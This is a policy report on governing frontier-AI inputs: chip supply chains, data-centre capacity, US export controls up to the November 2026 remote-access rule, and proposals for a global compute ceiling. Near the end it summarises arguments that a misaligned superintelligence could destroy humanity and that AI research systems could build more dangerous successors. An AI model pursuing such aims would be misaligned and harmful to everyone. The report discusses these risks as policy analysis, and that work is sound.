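# Tracking and limiting the supply of chips, data-centre capacity and model weights for frontier AI

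## Chips, data centres and model weights as scarce inputs

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, depend on three scarce inputs: tens of thousands of AI chips, data centres with enough electricity to run them, and model weights, the numbers that training produces. Because few companies make or hold any of these, governments and researchers have asked whether one or more states could track the inputs, decide who receives them, or slow their use. Specialists call such measures "compute governance" when they apply to chips and data centres, "compute" being short for computing power.

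There are roughly three views on what to do. Some people want governments to choose who gets the chips, mostly through export controls. Others want to cap everyone's computing power, including that of the leading companies at home. A third group would leave the supply alone. All three groups rely on factual claims about how many firms make the goods, how long a new factory takes to build, and whether anyone could hide the goods.

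### How developers make and run a model

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. During training, chips repeatedly pass text, images or other data through the network, measure the error in its output and adjust the numbers slightly. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance with feedback from people.

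*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI development, all of which depend on human talent. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years over the same period, so the rest of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They bought more because the returns were predictable. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase.

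Running a finished model, known as inference, takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps a few dozen per copy, but serving the public takes thousands. Sastry and colleagues collected older industry estimates that put inference at 60 per cent of Google's machine-learning energy use and, according to Nvidia, 80 to 90 per cent of the workload. Chips are therefore needed both to train a model and to run it on a large scale, and data centres supply the power, cooling and networking for both. The weights store the result of training, so anyone who obtains the file can run the model without paying to train it.

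### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is a total number of operations, such as 10^25 FLOP, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. Writers often abbreviate the two units in nearly the same way, although they differ as litres do from litres per minute.

The speed of AI chips is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, which performs at most about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to the specification used by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the world's stock of AI hardware. Epoch AI converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. This allows different chips to be added into one total, but Epoch AI cautions that chips have different strengths and weaknesses, so two stocks with the same total may not do the same work.

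US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the multiplication corrects for that. A chip that manages half as many operations on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones gets the same score either way. For the H100:

- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip
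- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the US rule of November 2026 that sets the limit of 12 million on remote access to chips by companies from China and certain other countries. The division above can be checked against an earlier rule, which had a cap of 790 million TPP per country. The division converts that cap to 49,900 H100s, and a Washington adviser quoted in Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* estimated nearly 50,000.

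758 chips fill 95 servers of eight chips each. At the 10.2 kilowatts per server that Sastry and colleagues cite, the servers draw just under a megawatt, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Running constantly at peak speed, which chips never achieve in real training runs, they would need a little over two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, a total that regulators have used as a threshold for large models.

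### From lithography machine to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factory that could make them. It nevertheless dominates the market, having shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5 per cent of the total for the leading designers, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000.

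The factory belongs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. There, machines project the circuit pattern onto discs of silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only commercial supplier of such machines and has said that it never shipped one to China, as eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* notes. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear soon. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the "3-nanometre" and "5-nanometre" generations of chips, in the account of Epoch AI. (The names once described the size of features on the chip and are now just labels for successive generations.)

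This line produces logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. A logic die is useless for large models without memory close by. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips between 2024 and 2025, while the logic die stayed at 13 to 14 per cent.

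Packaging then joins the die and the memory into one unit. The standard method is TSMC's CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), and TSMC controls nearly all the capacity for it. Intel offers a competing method, EMIB-T. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* points out that a shortage at this stage can delay deliveries even when the dies are ready.

The finished chips go into servers in data centres, where fast networking lets thousands of chips work on one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute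 they use.

In 2025 the main constraints on AI chip supply were packaging and memory. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used roughly 90 per cent of the world's supply of both but only 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI. Chip designers could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but had to wait for new capacity to get more packaging. Logic has since become harder to get. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* forecast that its supply would tighten as new AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin moved to the 3-nanometre process, and by September 2026 Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported short supply in TSMC's two newest generations as well as in packaging.

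Memory appears to be the scarcest input. Samsung has allotted its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) gives an SK Hynix estimate that demand for HBM is about twice the supply. Part of the cause is that each new generation needs larger dies and more layers, so every stack takes more factory work. CNews also reports that SK Hynix is effectively sold out until 2029. The company's own earnings presentation, cited in Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026), is more modest, with long-term contracts covering over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. These are forecasts by sellers in a boom, and SK Hynix shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak as investors worried that AI spending would slow.

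### Large orders and long waits

Economists call purchases lumpy when they come in a few big blocks instead of a steady flow, and AI hardware is an extreme case. A single entry for 1 November 2026 in the changelog of Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, gaining about 100,000 Nvidia B300 chips, 206 megawatts of power and $7.8 billion of capital cost. A day earlier, Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses, went from 42 to 210 megawatts with the addition of about 100,000 Google chips. A regulator who delayed one such step would delay about 100,000 chips.

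Buyers of memory chips commit to supply far ahead. Memory makers had finished much of their bargaining over 2027 capacity by early August 2026, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* (The Tribune) reports that Micron had committed over 75 per cent of its planned fiscal 2027 production and signed agreements running as far as 2031.

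New factories take longer still. TSMC has about 25 building projects under way and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, but the extra 3-nanometre plant it has announced for Tainan will not reach volume production until the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). A $13 billion SK Hynix plant will open in 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). Data centres go up faster, with the largest going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The supply of chips through 2027 therefore depends mostly on factories that already exist or are nearly finished, and neither a government nor a rich buyer can do much to raise it in that time.

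The largest sites now draw as much power as a city. The latest figures from Epoch AI put five at the top:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
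| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The order of the largest sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still lists Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. Epoch says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, and its two figures for Colossus 2 differ by less than that. It expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. By Epoch's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 FLOP in under ten hours, while the 758 chips in the earlier example would need two years.

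### Ordinary uses of the same goods

Export-control officials call a good dual-use when it serves both civilian and military ends, and AI chips are thoroughly dual-use. Graphics processors, which include Nvidia's AI chips, were first built to render images, and today the same chips that train frontier systems also detect payment fraud and recommend films. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions that the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggests that its drafters recognised this overlap. A single data centre can also host many customers and kinds of work at once, so its size alone does not show what its chips are used for.

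AI and consumer electronics also depend on some of the same suppliers. Nvidia competes with Apple for TSMC's best production lines. Memory makers have moved lines from ordinary memory to HBM, phones and laptops have become more expensive, and Samsung's analysts expect world smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10 per cent in 2026, CNews reports. Any rule that raises or lowers AI orders will also affect people who have no interest in AI.

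The same model weights can also serve both beneficial and harmful uses. A model that understands computer systems well enough to help one user find and repair their flaws may help another write a virus.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a better point of control than data, algorithms or talent, on account of four properties:

- **Detectable.** Large-scale training needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power.
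- **Excludable.** A chip is a physical object, and its holder can keep others from using it. While one user occupies it, another cannot.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips, and each model has a published speed.
- **Made by few suppliers.** Several steps in the chain have one dominant firm, and newcomers face very high barriers.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note that several of them worked at OpenAI and tell readers to treat this with healthy suspicion. Still, the supply chain of 2026 supports their claim about suppliers, and if anything the shortages have strengthened it. Detectability is weaker than it sounds because it depends on scale. The 758 chips draw about a hundredth of the power at which Epoch starts to track a US site, and they would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. Excludability is also limited, because the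 owner of a chip can shut a customer out, but a government can do so only if it has some leverage over the owner.

Data-centre capacity has some of the same properties. Large sites are hard to hide, and Epoch AI finds them through satellite images and building permits, though Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. A utility can refuse a connection, but Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that at least three of the seven sites in Stargate, OpenAI's US building programme, will burn natural gas on site to avoid waiting for the grid. Electrical capacity is easy to measure but is a poor guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because the chips differ. The large sites have few owners, but no single firm controls land, buildings and electricity as ASML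 controls lithography.

Model weights are the hardest of the three inputs to track and limit. Sastry and colleagues rate a trained model low on detectability, medium on excludability and low on quantifiability. Anyone with access can copy the file at almost no cost, leaving the original in place. A company can exclude outsiders while the weights stay secret, but after a leak or a deliberate release nobody can recall the copies. An inspector can measure the file's size but learns little from it about what the model can do. The paper does rate trained models high on concentration, since only some tens of organisations work at the frontier, but a model loses that advantage once its owner publishes the weights.

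### Tracking, allocation and throttling

Tracking means knowing how many units of an input exist, where they are and who holds them, an aim Sastry and colleagues call visibility. A register of chips would provide this information, and so would a duty on cloud companies to identify their large customers.

Allocation means deciding who may have an input and how much, and private firms already do this without government involvement. TSMC divides its packaging lines among its customers, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest share, and memory makers divide their output through long-term contracts. A state that grants or refuses export licences, or subsidises computing time for universities, is intervening in an allocation that private firms have already made.

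Throttling means slowing, capping or stopping the supply or use of an input, whoever holds it. Heim and colleagues describe a large public reserve of compute that a government could release or hold back to change the pace of AI progress. They also describe chips, which did not exist when they wrote, that would connect at high speed to only a few others and so be hard to combine into a large training cluster.

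Both allocation and throttling need some tracking, since a limit of 12 million TPP can't be enforced unless someone counts the chips. The time to intervene also differs by input. A government can act when a chip is sold, and perhaps later if the chip has functions that allow it. For a data centre, it can act when the operator needs a building permit or grid connection, and again whenever the operator adds a block of chips. For weights, it can act before the file leaves the developer's servers.

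## The case for choosing who gets advanced chips

Selective denial is already US policy. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and can approve each sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

### Why supporters focus on chips

Supporters of denying China advanced chips argue that chips are harder for it to replace than the other inputs to AI. China has skilled engineers, plenty of data and a fast-growing electricity supply, and research papers circulate freely across borders. But a Chinese developer that Nvidia refuses to supply will struggle to find equally good chips elsewhere, because nearly all competing chips depend on the same few suppliers. China makes its own AI chips, and people on all sides disagree about how soon these could replace imports.

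The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the newest rule, lists weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangerous uses of the computing power. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who has sponsored two chip bills, goes further in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describing an AI race with the Chinese Communist Party and predicting that "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority".

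On this view, even a temporary lead would be useful because the frontier moves fast. If the record for computing capacity at a single site kept doubling every seven months, a rival whose largest site stayed the same size would have at most about a tenth of the record capacity after two years. Chips also go out of date, so a country that buys this year's generation needs another licence to buy the next.

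That repeated need gives the seller leverage. A government that can refuse a licence can demand something in return for granting one, such as inspections or limits on use. It can also pressure third countries. BIS warns that countries which tolerate evasion of its newest rule may face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

The shortages of 2026 add a domestic argument, because selling a chip to a buyer in Shanghai may make a buyer in Texas wait.

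Officials tend to assert this case briefly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) that the most advanced US chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". But by then the Commerce Department had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of slightly older chips to Chinese buyers. Supporters of denying chips to China agree that it should stay behind but disagree about how far, and the rules have shifted with that disagreement.

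### The first limits and the chips built to fit them

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to send China any chip that both scored at least 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The second condition was aimed at training, because a fast chip with slow connections is less useful in a large cluster. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, scored 4,992 and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it narrowly met both conditions and needed a licence.

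The rule also covered computers containing such chips and certain chipmaking tools, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Earlier controls had relied heavily on lists of named companies and on bans on military use. A firm that was not on a list could buy chips and pass them on, and BIS tried to close that gap by restricting the product for the whole country.

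Nvidia responded with two models for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. They kept most of the speed of the A100 and H100 at the arithmetic used in AI but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so they needed no licence. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed from its test. Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 TPP or more now needed a licence. So did a weaker one scoring at least 1,600 if its performance density reached 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. For the H100:

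- 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Without the density test, a designer could have split a restricted chip into several small ones, each scoring below 4,800, and let the buyer combine them in a server. The 2023 rules also required a licence for chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, a phrase that caused trouble three years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips.

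Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368 TPP, less than a sixth of the H100's score, but reads its memory faster than the H100 does. The H20 was weak for training but good for inference, when a finished model answers users, because inference depends heavily on memory speed. The government began requiring licences for it in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant them.

BIS had already extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. No earlier rule had covered this memory as a separate product, and Chinese designers still depended on foreign suppliers for it, though they could get logic dies made at home. The rules were meant to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Most of this memory comes from South Korea, but BIS can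 control it through "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment.

Another gap was in the factories that make chips to order. In 2024 analysts found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei processor, although TSMC could not lawfully supply it to Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under this rule, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has the right status or other evidence shows that it is not.

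### Quotas for most of the world

Under all these rules, chips that could not go to China could still go to Malaysia or the Gulf, where a Chinese company might rent them or a smuggler might buy them. The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, days before the administration left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, each had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. OpenAI's Abilene site alone now has the equivalent of twenty such quotas.

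Buyers could avoid the quota in two ways. Orders did not count towards it if the buyer took no more than 26.9 million TPP in a year, about 1,700 H100s. Data-centre operators could also apply for approved status, which let them build more if they met security standards. The large American cloud companies could use this route in many countries at once, provided they kept at least three quarters of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one quota country. The rule also controlled some model weights.

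Supporters of denial saw the quotas as a way to stop smugglers, keep most of the world's frontier computing in the United States and allied countries, and give Washington something to bargain with elsewhere. Industry and several partner governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed the rule eighteen months later. The quotas therefore show how unpopular such a system was with those it would have bound, but they provide no evidence on whether it works.

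### Licences for the H200

The next change loosened the controls. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. It is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

A January 2026 rule put this into effect. BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it now reviewed them case by case if the chip scored below 21,000 TPP and stayed under a limit on memory speed. The H200 qualifies, at 15,832 TPP, but the main Blackwell chips do not. Exporters had to show that the sale would not leave American buyers short or take factory capacity away from them. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and shipments of a chip model to China could not exceed half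 the volume sold to US customers.

This case had a commercial weakness. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* notes that Huang has long argued that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market. The outright refusals had left that market to others. Licensing offered supporters of denial a compromise in which China would get good chips, but later and in numbers that Washington controlled.

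*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If all of them matched the H200, they would have about 60 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A *New York Times* investigation found that some other approved firms had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

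None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China, so it is unclear how the chips would have affected Chinese developers. The approvals show that case-by-case review can be generous or strict depending on who runs it, which is a problem for an argument that relies on careful selection.

### The rental loophole and the rule of November 2026

Meanwhile, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were renting computing time to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the same chips. The four countries became top-ten importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, far out of proportion to their economies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The 2023 rule barred shipping chips "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention renting out their use.

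The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its response in mid-November 2026, and the rule took effect on the 19th. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI, and states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual statement as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

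Under the main provision, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows that the site gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of remote computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list, Country Group D:5, has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. BIS reviews applications case by case rather than refusing them automatically.

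The limit applies to what these customers can use, whatever the size of the building. Take a data centre in Johor with 20,000 H100s:

- It rents 700 of them to a Chinese company: 700 × 15,832 ≈ 11.1 million TPP, and no licence is needed under this provision.
- It rents out 760: 760 × 15,832 ≈ 12.03 million TPP, and the requirement applies.

Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit if they are newer. A Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000, so about 330 would be enough. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The limit is also far below the H200 approvals, which gave Tencent permission to buy about 200 times as many chips as a Chinese company may now rent at one site without a licence.

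An operator cannot escape the rule by spreading a customer's chips over several linked buildings, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work as a single pool. BIS does not appear to add up capacity across unlinked sites, so a Chinese developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. The developer would have trouble using them together for one large training run, but could run many copies of a finished model on them. Law firms' summaries differ on whether the limit applies to each Chinese company or to all such customers of a data centre together.

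The obligation continues after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later starts serving a Chinese company above the limit, the operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale finds no exception for overseas data centres run by American companies. Data centres that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

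#### Checking the customer's customer

A Chinese company could hide behind an intermediary, so the rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter must consider whether a data centre's customer based outside China trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Singapore start-up that rents a large cluster and sells its model to a firm in Shenzhen might therefore trigger the requirement.

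Exporters must ask the data centre what checks it makes on its customers and who owns or controls them. Avoiding the answer does not protect exporters, because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. If the data centre will not or cannot provide the information, Holland & Knight and WilmerHale say that BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use. National Law Review takes a milder view, calling a refusal a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that existing rental contracts may not entitle suppliers to the information they need.

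BIS made one exemption, for commercial recommender systems, which rank products, posts or videos for each user. The agency considers them a lesser threat. The exemption applies only if the system does nothing else and the exporter files a report. A cluster that also trained a chatbot would not qualify, but BIS will depend largely on what companies tell it.

#### New destinations and duties for factories

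The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries and may add others. Holland & Knight report that the United Arab Emirates is also covered, with an exception for certain approved companies, but the rule's summary lists only the other five countries.

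Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the parties, destination, product and quantity each month. This makes it easier for Microsoft to expand in Malaysia than for a Malaysian competitor. The reports will also give BIS a running record it has lacked of many of the chips that enter these countries.

BIS tightened the January 2025 presumption for factories and packaging firms by removing some of the ways to show that an advanced chip is not restricted, mainly where the designer or its parent is in a country now subject to a licence requirement. The aim is to keep restricted countries' companies from having their own AI chips made in a third country. A separate provision requires a licence for any destination for certain AI chips whose designer has neither "approved" nor "authorized" status. Holland & Knight warn that designers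 based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule's tiers and quotas, along with its control on model weights. The replacement is narrower, since most countries outside the allied group no longer face any limit on their own purchases, but it is also more intrusive because it covers where a chip goes after the sale and who uses it.

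### Does BIS have the legal power?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports and later transfers of goods, software and technology. When a data centre rents out computing time, the chips stay where they are and the customer receives none of these. BIS used to treat such services as outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to guidance that WilmerHale quotes.

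The new rule gets around the problem by treating a change of use as a transfer. In BIS's view, an operator that switches its chips from a permitted use to a forbidden one has transferred them within the country. BIS had previously supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale thinks this support suggests that BIS once believed it needed a new statute. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that the House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

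BIS has long made exports depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, so the rule's requirement for a licence to export chips to a suspect data centre is a modest step. The demand that existing data centres obtain a licence within 90 days is harder to defend. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which legal prohibition such a licence would lift.

BIS also maintains that the phrase "for an entity" has always covered cases in which a Chinese company was the purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. Many operators had built their business on the opposite reading, and BIS had done little to correct them.

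### The bills in Congress

A statute could settle some of these doubts and would make the controls harder for a president to relax. Members of both parties have been trying to pass one as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades.

Their first attempt was the Gain AI Act of 2025, which Banks sponsored. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other adversaries. The Senate passed it, but Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got it removed from the final defence bill. Banks says its core principles survived in the H200 rule, and the rule's conditions on American supply do resemble the act's.

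His second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on the most advanced chips into law. The Senate version of July 2026 would also forbid blanket approvals for weaker AI chips. Before licensing those, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce US supply, divert factory capacity or help unauthorised users gain remote access. The House bill, as introduced, would instead give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences, during which it could block them by joint resolution. That check is limited because a joint resolution normally needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to override his veto.

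The White House has since added provisions against remote access from China. Accounts of the latest version differ on how long the chip ban would last. Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent, while Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports that it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. American toolmakers already face strict limits on sales to China, but Dutch and Japanese companies can still make some sales that the bill's sponsors want to stop. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Under the bill, US officials would negotiate with allied governments for a period and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier draft would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened the ban to a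 requirement for US permission. Control over maintenance gives strong leverage because lithography machines need regular servicing by the manufacturer's engineers.

Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, approved both bills for the defence package on 3 December 2026, along with a third, the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips after sale. As of Eastland's report on 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and the package still had to pass. President Trump has repeatedly backed keeping Blackwell chips from China but had not publicly endorsed the bills when The Korea Times reported on them in November.

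## The case for a ceiling on everyone's computing power

Refusing to sell chips to China still lets companies in the United States and allied countries buy as many as they can afford. Another group of researchers thinks the danger lies in how much computing power anyone uses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty assumes that if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. On that assumption, an American data centre is as dangerous as a Chinese one, and a limit on computing power should apply to both.

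The case for a ceiling starts from a worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and nobody can edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which gives the full text of the treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build a superintelligence, defined in the paper as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A survey of opinion can't establish the size of the risk, but Scher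 and colleagues argue that even 10 per cent is far more than governments tolerate from, for example, nuclear power. Readers who put the figure much lower will find the rest of the case weaker, though a halt might still appeal to people worried about mass unemployment or misuse.

One country could not achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

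### Acting before a dangerous model exists

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* for early restraint because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A government that wants to prevent a large training run has to watch only a limited number of big sites, but to stop people from using a finished model, it would have to watch every small cluster that could run one.

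Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because even a developer who had erased every copy could not prove it to a rival state. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions, and the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI treaty, defines dangerous models broadly, including those that could help build a catastrophic successor and those that someone could modify to do so. A system able to do AI research would qualify even if it could not harm anyone directly, because it could find ways to reduce the computing power its successors need.

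He lists 15 developments that could deprive governments of the option of restraint and rates how easily they could reverse each one. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the public release of a dangerous model. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. The remaining four, including lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspection, are reversible. Governments may cause some of these developments themselves, because a state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand.

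Barnett can't say how close any of these points is. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until it is trained, so he advises acting early. The same reasoning would have applied five years ago, so it doesn't show that the option is about to disappear. It better supports cheap preparation, and his recommendations stop short of a halt. He wants governments to locate AI chips, steer small buyers towards cloud services, keep chipmaking tools in few countries, fund research on monitoring and start talking to China. Some of these steps would also suit people who only want to keep chips from China.

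### How the MIRI treaty would work

Scher and colleagues set out their treaty article by article. The United States and China would form an executive council and each hold a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections.

The treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute in advance. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

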